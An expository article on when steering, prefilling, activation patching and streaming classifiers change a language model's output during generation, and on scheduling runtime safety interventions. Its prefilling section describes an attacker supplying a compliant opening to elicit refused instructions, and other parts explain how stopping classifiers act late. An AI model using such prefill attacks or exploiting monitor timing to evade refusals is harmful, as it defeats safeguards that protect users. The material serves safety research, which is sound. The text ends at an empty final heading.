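# When an Intervention on a Language Model Takes Hold During Generation, and How to Schedule Safety Interventions

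## How a language model writes text, and three ways to intervene

A large language model writes a response one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Whoever runs the model can intervene by supplying the opening words of the response, changing the numbers inside the model, or stopping the response partway through. The same intervention can determine the whole response at one point in the text and have almost no effect at another, so an operator who wants to prevent a harmful answer has to choose when to intervene as well as how.

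### From prompt to response

A model might answer the prompt "How do I pick a lock?" with instructions or decline to answer. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Many short words are single tokens, while longer or rarer words break into several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an account of a browser tool for looking inside language models. A token's place in the sequence is its position.

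The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. The activations at one position, from the lowest layer to the highest, form that position's residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these as parallel streams that every layer reads from and writes to.

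Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write a layer's work at position i as two additions to the stream:

uᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = uᵢ + MLP(uᵢ)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position by itself. Attention brings in information from other positions. For this purpose each position computes three vectors from its activation: a query q, a key k and a value v. The model compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and all earlier positions, and the output is a weighted average of their values:

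output at i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the weights add up to one. Attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, so only attention at the last position covers the whole text so far.

To produce the next token, the model converts the final layer's activation at that last position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). T is the temperature, and a low value concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. Software then draws one token at random, usually after excluding the unlikely ones. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, uses a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 (keep only the 20 most likely tokens) and a top-p of 0.95 (keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities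 add up to at least 95%). Because the draw is random, the lock-picking prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and instructions on the next.

Generation has two phases, prompt processing and decoding. In prompt processing, the model makes one pass over the entire prompt and produces the first token of the response from the last prompt position. (Engineers also call this pass "prefill", which is different from the prefilling described below.) Each later token takes one decoding step, in which the software appends the latest token to the text and the model makes another pass to produce the next. An intervention meant to change the first response token must therefore act at the last prompt position or earlier, because that token is already fixed by the time the model processes it.

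Since earlier positions cannot read later ones, their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model saves work by storing them in a key–value cache and computing new ones only for the newest token at each decoding step. Every later position can therefore read the keys and values stored at a position, whether or not they were altered.

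Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary text before they give the answer. They generate both in the same way, one token at a time. The reasoning may run for thousands of tokens before the answer begins, and an intervention can act on the reasoning, the answer or both.

### Steering, prefilling and activation patching

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs:

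h′ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the push, and the number α sets its strength. To get a v for refusal, a researcher can collect pairs of prompts, one that the model refuses and one that it answers, record the activations at a chosen layer and position, and average the differences. Adding this v while the model responds to "How do I pick a lock?" should make openings such as "Sorry" more probable, and a negative α should make them less probable. Values of α can't be compared across methods, because each method scales the push differently. Vitenko multiplies the push by the length of the current activation, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the activation. The push is applied only at paragraph breaks in the chain of thought.

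Some researchers build v with a sparse autoencoder, a separate, simpler network trained to break activations into recognisable parts. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector per active feature, scaled by that feature's strength. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing a person can name, such as insulting language, and its decoder vector serves as a steering direction for it. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares feature strengths on texts that show a behaviour with those on neutral texts, picks the features that increase most, and combines their decoder vectors into one direction of length one.

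Prefilling means writing the opening tokens of the response for the model, which then continues from them. On the lock-picking prompt, an operator could supply "I can't help with that, because", and an attacker could supply "Sure, first you need". Anthropic's older guide to its Claude models, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended the technique for controlling the output format and skipping preambles. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward reject a request that ends in a partly written response, though earlier Claude models still accept one. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can prefill whatever they like.

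Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run, to see whether the output changes. Some authors call it causal tracing. Lincroft and colleagues describe it as three passes. For the lock-picking prompt these would be:

1. Run a source prompt that differs as little as possible, say "How do I fix a lock?", and store its activations.
2. Run the target prompt, "How do I pick a lock?", and note how probable a refusal is.
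3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one position, such as the word "pick", put in the stored activation for "fix".

In the third pass, the model computes everything as usual up to the chosen spot, where its activation is replaced with the substitute, and then continues from there. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run this way. If the refusal becomes much less probable, that one activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information that mattered was also present somewhere else. Patching is mainly used to find where an outcome comes from, whereas steering and prefilling are used to change it.

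### How a change reaches later positions

Zhu and Zhu both describe two ways a change at one position can affect later text, through the cache and through the words.

On the cache route, the change alters stored activations that later positions read. Suppose steering adds v at layer 15 while the model processes one token. This changes the residual stream at that position from layer 15 upward, along with the keys and values that the higher layers compute from it and store. Later positions take in the altered values through attention, the only way they can inside the model, because every other operation in a layer works on each token separately (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026, *Controllable AI*). A change applied after the last layer's attention does not alter the cache and can only affect which token comes next.

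Some methods use this route on purpose. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt normally, add steering vectors to the cached keys and values at one position, and make no further changes during generation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a similar method that rescales cached values once, during prompt processing, and reuses the rescaled values at every decoding step.

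On the text route, the change alters a sampled token, which becomes part of the text that the model continues. As an invented example, suppose the response to the lock-picking prompt opens with "Sorry" half the time and "Sure" half the time, and that 98% of the "Sorry" responses are refusals, against 4% of the "Sure" responses. The chance of a refusal is then 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 51%. Suppose steering then acts only where the model chooses the first word, and raises the chance of "Sorry" to 90%. Leaving the cache aside, the chance of a refusal rises to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 89%, even though the unmodified model writes every word after the first.

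This is why an effect can continue after the intervention ends. Once the software has drawn "Sorry", the word is part of the text, whether or not an intervention caused it, and the model goes on to write what usually follows such a word. Each further sentence of refusal makes the next one more likely. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, expected steered text to gain influence in this way as a response grows, and suspected that a constant push might therefore be too disruptive later on. If a push is too weak to change any token, any remaining effect has to come through the cache. An early word also only makes some continuations more likely, so a response that opens with "Sorry" can still explain how to pick the lock.

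Experimenters can separate the two routes in two ways. One is to discard the cache after steering stops and have the unmodified model reprocess the same text, so any remaining effect must come from the words. The other is to force the same words in a steered and an unsteered run, in which case any remaining difference must come through the cache. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes an experiment of the second kind. The experimenters edit the model's computation just before a numerical answer and remove the edit after prompt processing. They then swap cached entries between edited and unedited runs before the model processes a first digit that both runs share.

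### Runtime safety interventions

A runtime safety intervention is any mechanism meant to prevent harm by acting on a response while the model is producing it, without changing the model's weights. Training remains the main way to make a model behave well, but Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that training cannot account in advance for every user, task and setting on which safe behaviour depends. They conclude that reliable behaviour requires monitoring and correcting the model as it runs.

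The simplest kind in use is a classifier that can stop the response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, since Claude 4, separate classifiers have monitored responses as they stream to the user and stopped any in which they detected a policy violation. The sample output on that page contains a fragment of text sent before the stop. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard such fragments.

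Developers can also have a second model take over after the stop. If the response is streamed, the second model continues from the text written so far. This leaves the text route open but closes the cache route, because the second model computes its own activations. If the response is not streamed, the second model answers from the beginning without seeing the partial text, which closes both routes.

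Steering, the third kind of intervention, is so far mainly a research method because it requires access to a model's activations. Researchers use it, for example, to push text away from toxic content, either at every token or only when some signal triggers it.

All three interventions have drawbacks when applied everywhere. For steering, Eshraghi and colleagues explain that many tokens already fit the desired behaviour, so pushing them gains little. Yet every push moves the activations further from those seen in training, and over a long response these shifts build up and the writing gets worse. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a geometric argument. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that cannot make them all perpendicular, and pushing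 on one will disturb others. Classifiers have a different drawback, since Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in fields such as cybersecurity can trigger them.

Acting late has drawbacks too. The harmful passage may already be on the user's screen. It is also in the model's context, where it makes further harmful text more likely through the text route, so a late correction has to counteract the influence of all the earlier text.

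An intervention takes hold once the changed outcome remains likely even if the intervention stops. A schedule is the rule for where an intervention acts and how strongly. At what point in a response does an intervention take hold, and which schedule makes a safe outcome take hold with the least damage to the rest of what the model writes?

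## Measuring when an outcome is settled and when an intervention takes hold

To find out when an intervention takes hold, an experimenter needs to know how the likely outcome changes over an ordinary response, what the intervention does when it starts and stops at different positions, and whether its effect travels through the words or through the cache. The experimenter measures all three by cutting a response at some position, letting the model finish it many times, and counting how often each outcome occurs.

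### Step 1: the outcome curve

Suppose the model has written ten tokens of a response to the lock-picking prompt. An experimenter can sample 50 continuations, label each finished response as a refusal or not, and use the share of refusals to estimate p₁₀, the probability of a refusal given those ten tokens. Repeating this at every position gives the outcome curve. Where the curve is flat, the tokens change the wording but not the probability of a refusal. A jump marks a forking point, and a short stretch that decides the outcome is a critical window. The outcome is settled once the curve reaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

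Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced this measurement as Forking Paths Analysis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each question, the model first wrote a base response, always choosing the most probable token. At each position in that response, the researchers took up to ten possible next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and weighted the outcomes by GPT-3.5's probabilities. Analysing one response took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

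In one of the paper's questions, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome. At token 34 the model began to write "Mia Sara", and from then on nearly every continuation ended in that wrong answer. Some forks came at less obvious places. In an arithmetic problem, an opening parenthesis made $3,528 the most likely answer, while the word "by" at the same position made it $504.

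To separate real jumps from noise, the experimenters fitted each curve with straight segments and measured how strongly the data favoured at least one break between segments. They found a break in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on exam questions, 7% on short stories and none on coin-flip puzzles. These shares are rough because each task had only about 30 questions, but they show that many responses have no jump. In most of those responses, the model was confident of one answer throughout.

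A curve along one response also doesn't show the branches that the response did not take. Suppose a token with a 6% probability would turn a refusal into instructions. It can lower the curve by at most six percentage points, and the dip disappears as soon as the model draws a different token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues therefore also estimated the chance of reaching the end of a response without drawing any token that would sharply shift the outcome probabilities (by about 42 percentage points when there are two possible outcomes). The average chance was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. A flat curve along one refusal therefore does not rule out a harmful branch one token away.

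### Sampling error and cost

With S independent continuations, the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/S), which is 0.07 for p = 0.5 and S = 50. The difference between two neighbouring positions has a standard error of 0.10, so if the true curve stayed flat at 0.5 over 100 positions, about five of the 99 differences would exceed 0.2 in either direction by chance. If each continuation runs to 400 tokens, estimating the whole curve requires generating 100 × 50 × 400 = 2 million tokens, and halving the error requires four times as many.

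In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the movement in such curves is noise and how far the computation can be reduced. They generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence, because its responses are much longer. With hundreds of continuations per branch, the curves became smooth nearly everywhere except at the forks. The disagreement between independent estimates fell almost exactly as 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations per branch. The measured slopes on a log-log plot were about −0.48 to −0.49, close to the predicted −0.5. Small wiggles in a curve estimated from few continuations are therefore mostly sampling error.

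This regularity allows an estimate from fewer samples. *Forking Fast* uses a change-point algorithm to divide the response into segments, then averages the counts of neighbouring positions within each segment. On Llama, with measurements at every fourth token, smoothing made 5 continuations per branch about as accurate as 25 unsmoothed ones, and 30 about as accurate as 100. At 100 continuations, smoothing no longer helped. For one question, 20 continuations at every second token recovered the same forking points as 1,000 at every token, with 1% as many samples.

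Wider spacing saves tokens too, but it can miss the forks. Within ten tokens of a fork, with 30 continuations per branch, the average error in the outcome probabilities was 0.07 with measurements every 4 tokens, 0.09 with every 8 and 0.16 with every 16. At wider spacings the error stopped growing because the method had already missed the fork. Smoothing also lost its advantage at the largest forks, and its 90% error bands contained the reference value only 48–64% of the time on the questions used for development. If a schedule depends on the exact position of a fork, it is safer to sample densely around the fork and leave the samples unsmoothed.

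An experimenter can combine the two by sampling sparsely and then narrowing down. For example, the refusal share might be 0.3 at token 20 and 0.9 at token 40. The experimenter tests the midpoint, then repeats on whichever half contains the larger change, and can locate a single jump by testing about five more positions. With 50 continuations of 400 tokens at each position, this requires generating 100,000 tokens. The search finds only net changes, so it misses a jump that reverses before the next sampled position.

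Looking for positions where the next-token probabilities are spread over several tokens takes even less compute, because it needs no continuations, but it produces many false alarms. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model split between "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to the same answer. *CreditFilter* (2026), a paper on training models with rewards, splits the importance of a position into the probability of branching there, which can be read directly from the model's output, and the consequence of branching, which can be measured only with continuations. The probability of branching limits how important a position can be. If the model gives one token 99% probability, the expected squared step in the outcome curve at that position is at most 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Next-token probabilities can therefore rule out a position as a natural fork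 but can't confirm that it is one.

### How much of the decision each stretch makes

A jump shows what happened in one response. To work out what share of the decision the first five tokens make on average, let Y be 1 if the finished response is a refusal and 0 if it is not, and let pₜ be the probability that Y = 1 given the first t tokens. Averaged over the tokens the model might draw next, the new probability equals the old one:

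E[pₜ₊₁ | first t tokens] = pₜ

A sequence with this property is a martingale. It can jump, and one direction may be likelier than the other, but the possible rises and falls cancel out on average. It follows that the average square of p grows at each token by exactly the average squared step:

E[pₜ₊₁²] = E[pₜ²] + E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²]

Adding this up over the whole response leaves only the two ends. At the start the square is p₀². At the end p equals Y, and because Y is 0 or 1, its square is also Y, which averages p₀. The squared steps must therefore add up, on average, to

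E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀)

The economists Augenblick and Rabin use this rule in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. Their example is the belief that two coin tosses will both come up heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to 0 and the squared steps add up to 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4. *CreditFilter* states the same identity for language-model responses, with a reward in place of the refusal. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), which studies robot-control models, extends the identity to any position t, from which the remaining squared steps add up to pₜ(1 − pₜ) on average.

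Suppose the refusal probability is 0.3 before the response begins, and the first five tokens change it to either 0.05 or 0.95. For the average to stay at 0.3, the change to 0.95 must happen about 28% of the time. The expected squared change is then 0.28 × 0.65² + 0.72 × 0.25², or about 0.16. Over the whole response, the expected squared change is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the first five tokens account for about 77% of the decision and the rest of the response for 23%.

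Two mistakes can spoil this calculation. The first is generating the base response differently from the continuations. Suppose the next token has a 60% chance of raising the refusal probability to 0.9 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.1, so the current value is 0.58. If the base response is built from the most probable token at each step, as in Forking Paths Analysis, the refusal probability always rises to 0.9 and the martingale rule fails. The calculation needs many base responses, all sampled at the ordinary temperature.

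The other mistake is to square noisy estimates. Near p = 0.5, with 50 continuations per position, sampling error alone adds about 0.01 to each squared step, or about 1 over 99 steps. That is four times the largest total the rule allows. Augenblick and Rabin also warn that large measurement errors push the sum upward. One remedy is to split the continuations at each position into two halves, estimate each step separately from each half, and multiply the two estimates. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the product is correct on average.

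The outcome curve measures only natural branching, meaning the choices the model makes when nobody interferes. If a model refuses a prompt 99.9% of the time, its curve is flat because the outcome is almost settled from the start. An attacker who prefills "Sure, first you need" might still get instructions. The curve would not reflect this because it gives almost no weight to an opening that the model would almost never write. To measure how much an intervention can change the outcome, researchers have to apply it.

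### Step 2: starting and stopping the intervention

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the outcome curve with the effect of steering. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct four reasoning questions it was uncertain about, and built a steering vector from responses that did and did not end in a chosen answer. They then started steering at each position in turn, sampled ten continuations, and recorded how much more often the chosen answer appeared. In their main example, the model wrote "loss" at token 114, which shifted the outcome from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. Steering toward the profit worked fairly well before that token and almost never afterwards.

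In that experiment, steering never stopped once it had started, so a later start also meant fewer steered tokens. Losing one steered token cannot explain a sudden collapse at token 114, but having fewer steered tokens could contribute to a gradual decline elsewhere. The reported correlation of 0.57 is between steering success and the chosen answer's existing probability, both on log scales. It shows that answers that were already likely are easier to produce, which is not quite the same as showing that the model is easier to steer when it is uncertain.

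A pulse sweep avoids the problem of duration by applying the intervention for only one decoding step. The experimenter cuts an ordinary response before position t, applies the pulse, and lets the unmodified model finish. Comparing continuations with and without the pulse at every t shows where an intervention of fixed size and length has the most effect. Single pulses can be weak, so the sweep needs more samples than an outcome curve. For example, if the outcome's frequency rises from 0.5 in 200 continuations without the pulse to 0.6 in 200 with it, the difference is only about two standard errors.

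A pulse may also be too short to work at all, even where a longer intervention would succeed. The experimenter therefore needs to vary the start a and the stop b separately and measure

E(a, b) = P(outcome, intervention on from a to b) − P(outcome, no intervention)

Here is an invented example for refusals on the lock-picking prompt, with steering from the last prompt position onward:

| Steering stops after | Share of refusals | Effect | Share of the full effect |
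|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.20 | – | – |
| 1 position | 0.45 | 0.25 | 35% |
| 3 positions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 83% |
| 5 positions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 97% |
| End of response | 0.92 | 0.72 | 100% |

Onset is the earliest stop at which the effect is clearly larger than sampling error. In the table, that is one position if each share comes from at least 50 continuations. The intervention takes hold at the earliest stop after which the changed outcome remains likely, as judged by a threshold the experimenter should fix in advance. If refusals must be at least 85% at that stop and every later stop tested, steering takes hold between the fourth and fifth positions. Repeating the sweep from later starts shows how long an operator can delay the intervention and still have it take hold.

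To measure how well an effect persists after the intervention stops, the experimenter tracks a feature of the text, such as the rudeness of each sentence. They divide the effect on that feature k tokens after the stop by the effect at the stop, and plot the ratio against k. The effect on such a feature can fade, whereas the average probability of a final refusal stays where the intervention left it, because the model samples normally again after the stop and the martingale rule applies.

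When steering starts can matter more than how many tokens are steered. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering a model toward acting on its own instead of asking the user. Steering at all positions reduced asking by 0.76 standard deviations, and steering only during prompt processing reduced it by 0.64. Steering only during decoding reduced it by 0.20, which was not distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that whether the model asks or acts is settled while it processes the prompt. This is plausible, but the model also carries information forward in a recurrent state, a running summary updated with each token, so models that rely only on attention may behave differently. The conditions also steered different numbers of tokens.

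To separate timing from amount, the experimenter needs to match the total dose, which is the strength α added up over all steered positions. Five positions at α = 1 have the same total as one position at α = 5. Matching the sum does not guarantee the same effect, however, because later tokens attend more to some positions than to others. Zhu and Zhu derive a correction for this. If steering adds λv at many positions, the strength for a single position that best imitates it is

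β = λ × (attention weight on all the steered positions) / (attention weight on the single position)

With λ = 0.1 over 128 positions that all receive equal attention, β is 12.8. If the chosen position receives four times as much attention as each other position, β falls to about 3.3. In a test on 100 prompts, the strength given by this formula matched the attention output most closely among those they tried. They caution that the formula does not identify the best strength for changing behaviour, because steering at many positions also changes the activations that follow. A careful sweep therefore tests several strengths at each duration and reports results both for equal strength per token and for equal total dose.

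### Step 3: separating the words from the cache

A start–stop sweep shows that an effect outlasts the intervention, but not how it persists. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they cannot determine from their behavioural experiments whether the effect persists through altered internal states or through the generated text. An experimenter can distinguish the two by discarding the cache and having the unmodified model reprocess the steered text. This has to happen exactly where the intervention stops, because the altered cache would influence any text the model writes afterwards.

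Continuing the invented example, suppose the model refuses 20% of the time without steering, and 90% of the time when steering stops after five positions but the altered cache stays in place. If the unmodified model reprocesses the steered text and refuses in 75% of its continuations, the words account for 55 percentage points of the effect and the cache adds 15. This split matters when a second model takes over a partly written response, because only the effect of the words can carry over.

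Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran this test on seven open-weight models in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They studied whether models act on internal states associated with good and bad feelings, but the design applies to any steering vector. The model described two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. While it read and wrote about one of them, they steered it with a vector running from unpleasant to pleasant states. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

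In the main model, OLMo-2-32B, pleasant steering made the descriptions more positive, and this text shifted the choice even after the unmodified model had reprocessed it. Keeping the original cache shifted the choice further in the same direction. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, so the result depended on the steering vector's direction and not only its length. Five of the seven models showed effects through both the text and the cache.

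Berg and Kaiser tested whether the altered cache only amplified text that steering had already changed. They had the model write all the descriptions without steering, then applied steering only while it reprocessed them to build the cache, so the text was the same in every condition. The cache effect was about as large as before, with detectable differences of 11–16% in three models. It appeared even when the descriptions were empty and the conversation contained only the zone names.

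The cache can therefore carry an effect independently of the words. The size of that effect in a safety setting is still unknown, because Berg and Kaiser steered over many tokens in six turns and measured a single short choice immediately afterwards. The relative contributions of the cache and the words could be very different after one steered token, or after several hundred tokens of ordinary text.

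### Common errors

The most common mistake is to confuse the timing of an intervention with its amount. If an experiment steers from position t to the end, earlier starts get a larger total dose, which makes early intervention look better than it is. Matching the total dose corrects this only roughly. When Berg and Kaiser held the total strength fixed, concentrating it in one exposure tended to have a larger effect than spreading it over several. So if brief, strong steering outperforms long, weak steering, the reason may be its concentration rather than its position. Applying the same brief, strong steering at a later position would show which.

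Another error is to test the model on text it would not have written itself. Forcing the same words in a steered and an unsteered run isolates the effect of the cache, but the words may be very improbable in one of the runs, and the model may react to the mismatch. Forking Paths Analysis limits the problem by substituting only tokens with a probability of at least 5%. In other designs, the experimenter can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the forced text and to its own. The experimenter can also repeat the test in reverse, as Berg and Kaiser did when they steered over text written without steering.

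The label has to come from the finished response. Judging only the first few tokens saves compute but is misleading, since a response that opens with "Sorry" may not be a refusal. Length limits can also make labels misleading. In one example in *Forking Fast*, the fork was the point at which continuations stopped reaching any answer. The experimenter needs a separate label for unfinished responses, and a limit high enough that few continuations reach it.

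Averages across responses can hide forks. Suppose that in each of 100 responses the refusal probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 at a single token, but the jumps are spread evenly over the first 100 positions. The average curve then rises in a straight line, which wrongly suggests that the decision is gradual and that timing hardly matters. An intervention at a fixed position would come too late for some responses and too early for others. Lining up the curves at each response's fork before averaging them avoids this problem. However, lining up noisy curves at their largest jumps produces a jump even where none exists, so researchers should use half of the continuations to locate the fork and the other half to measure its size.

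## Finding the positions that carry an effect with activation patching

Activation patching helps find where the model holds the information that decides the outcome, while a start–stop sweep only shows how long an intervention has to run. For the lock-picking prompt, this information could be at the word "pick", at the end of the question, or at the tokens just before the response. Patching tests these positions one at a time by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how much the outcome changes.

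### Patching one position at a time

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other, and should differ only in what the experimenter wants to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the method finds only the parts of the model that deal with this difference. If the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while using an Italian translation traces the language. Similarly, a single pair such as "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I fix a lock?" might trace the meanings of the verbs rather than harmfulness, so a study of refusal needs many different pairs.

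The experimenter repeats the patched run for every combination of layer and position, replacing one activation each time. To score each run, they can subtract the model's raw scores (logits) for two possible first tokens, M = z("Sorry") − z("Sure"). The normalised effect is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch transfers:

effect = (M_patched − M_target) / (M_source − M_target)

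Suppose M is 3 for the lock-picking prompt and −5 for the lock-fixing prompt. If copying one activation from the lock-picking run into the lock-fixing run raises M from −5 to 1, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

Here are invented results for a 32-layer model, with lock-picking as the source. The last column is a template token, one of the fixed markers that chat software puts around each message.

| Where the patch acts | "pick" / "fix" | "?" | Last template token before the response |
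|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After layer 12 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After layer 20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| After layer 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows would look the same in any model. Before layer 1, the prompts differ only in one word, so replacing it turns one prompt into the other. After layer 32, the model computes the first response token from the last position alone. Only the middle rows are informative, and they show the information moving from the verb toward the end of the prompt. The 1.00 in the bottom corner applies only to the first token of the response, because the model still computes every later token using the cache of the lock-fixing prompt.

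Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because each part of the model adds to the logits roughly independently. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the target run usually gives the unwanted token a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that logit and look like a partial success. The experimenter should therefore check both logits separately. The effect can also exceed 1 when a patch transfers the parts of the model that favour the outcome but not those that work against it.

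In the best-known early use of the method, in 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how models recall facts. They added random noise to the vectors representing the prompt, then restored activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Most researchers have since switched to paired prompts, partly because the results depended heavily on the amount of noise. In these studies the outcome was a single token, such as "Rome", so one score at one position was enough to measure it.

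### Restoring an outcome and removing it

Copying from the lock-picking run into the lock-fixing run tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring about a refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the refusal depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and show with a simple case why they can disagree. Suppose two positions, A and B, can each carry a signal that the request is harmful:

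| How the model uses the signals | Restore the signal at A only | Remove the signal at A only |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough for a refusal | The refusal returns | The refusal remains |
| A refusal needs both | No refusal | The refusal disappears |

Testing only removal will miss A in the first case, and testing only restoration will miss it in the second. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about published claims. A patch that changes the output shows one sufficient way to control it, but other ways may work equally well, and the model may not need this one.

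Restoring an activation in a high layer also restores everything the source run computed below it. A score of 0.98 at the last template token can therefore mean that the model computed the decision at that token, or that it computed the decision elsewhere and the result had reached that token by that layer.

### When the outcome is a long response

Once a patched run samples a different token from the other run, the two texts diverge. Token 40 may be halfway through an apology in one response and in the second step of the instructions in the other, so an activation copied between them no longer comes from a comparable point in the text. The first token is also a poor measure of the outcome, since "Sorry" does not guarantee a refusal.

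Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, avoid the problem by scoring fixed responses instead of letting the patched model write new ones. They start from pairs such as "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb", and record the model's response to each. They then run the flower prompt while patching one attention head from the bomb prompt. (Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each have their own queries, keys and values.) The head's score is

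log P(response to the bomb prompt) − log P(response to the flower prompt)

with both probabilities computed for the patched model on the flower prompt. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because the text is fixed, the positions always correspond, and no judge has to read the output. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched score, but that score is the same for every head and so cannot affect the ranking.

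The team used 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks: inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) and switching from prose to verse. They steered the highest-ranked heads in three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all steering strengths, numbers of heads, tasks and models, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and 27% with random heads. Attribution patching, a faster approximation, also reached 40% and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every head. On prompts from other datasets, the best settings induced refusals 40–80% of the time but reduced sycophancy only 10–30% of the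 time.

Generative Causal Mediation extends patching to long responses, but it ranks heads rather than positions. Much of a head's score may come from the first few tokens, because once the opening of a refusal is in the text, the rest is likely with or without the patch. Splitting the score by token would show how much each part of the response contributes.

Few studies patch along a chain of thought. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 arithmetic word problems. They made the model end its reasoning with "The answer is", then copied attention head outputs from each reasoning token into the position after the same phrase in a run without reasoning. Patching single heads had no meaningful effect, but patching many together moved the output toward that of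 the reasoning run. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not help.

The same team also switched off the heads they had identified, which cut accuracy with reasoning from 66% to 0%. Switching off randomly chosen heads cut it to 38%, but switching off heads chosen for their response to random activations cut it to between 13% and 28%, so some of the damage probably comes from disturbing sensitive heads in general. The design is also limited for questions of timing, because it shows that a reasoning token's activation can influence the answer when placed directly before it, but not that the activation does so from its original position.

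Two other studies avoid the problem of text that doesn't line up between runs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that reasons in exactly six internal steps instead of words, so every run has the same layout. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) patches sparse-autoencoder features from reasoning runs and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Both study reasoning tasks rather than refusal.

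To patch refusal across a response, an experimenter could force the same neutral opening after both prompts. Suppose the model then refuses 60% of the time after the lock-picking prompt and 2% after the lock-fixing prompt. The experimenter copies the activations at one response position from the lock-picking run into the lock-fixing run, samples continuations from the end of the opening, and puts the refusal shares into the formula in place of M. With 50 continuations and a patched refusal share of 30%, the effect has a standard error of about 0.11, so this test would detect only positions that carry a large part of the difference.

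### Where refusal and perceived harmfulness are carried

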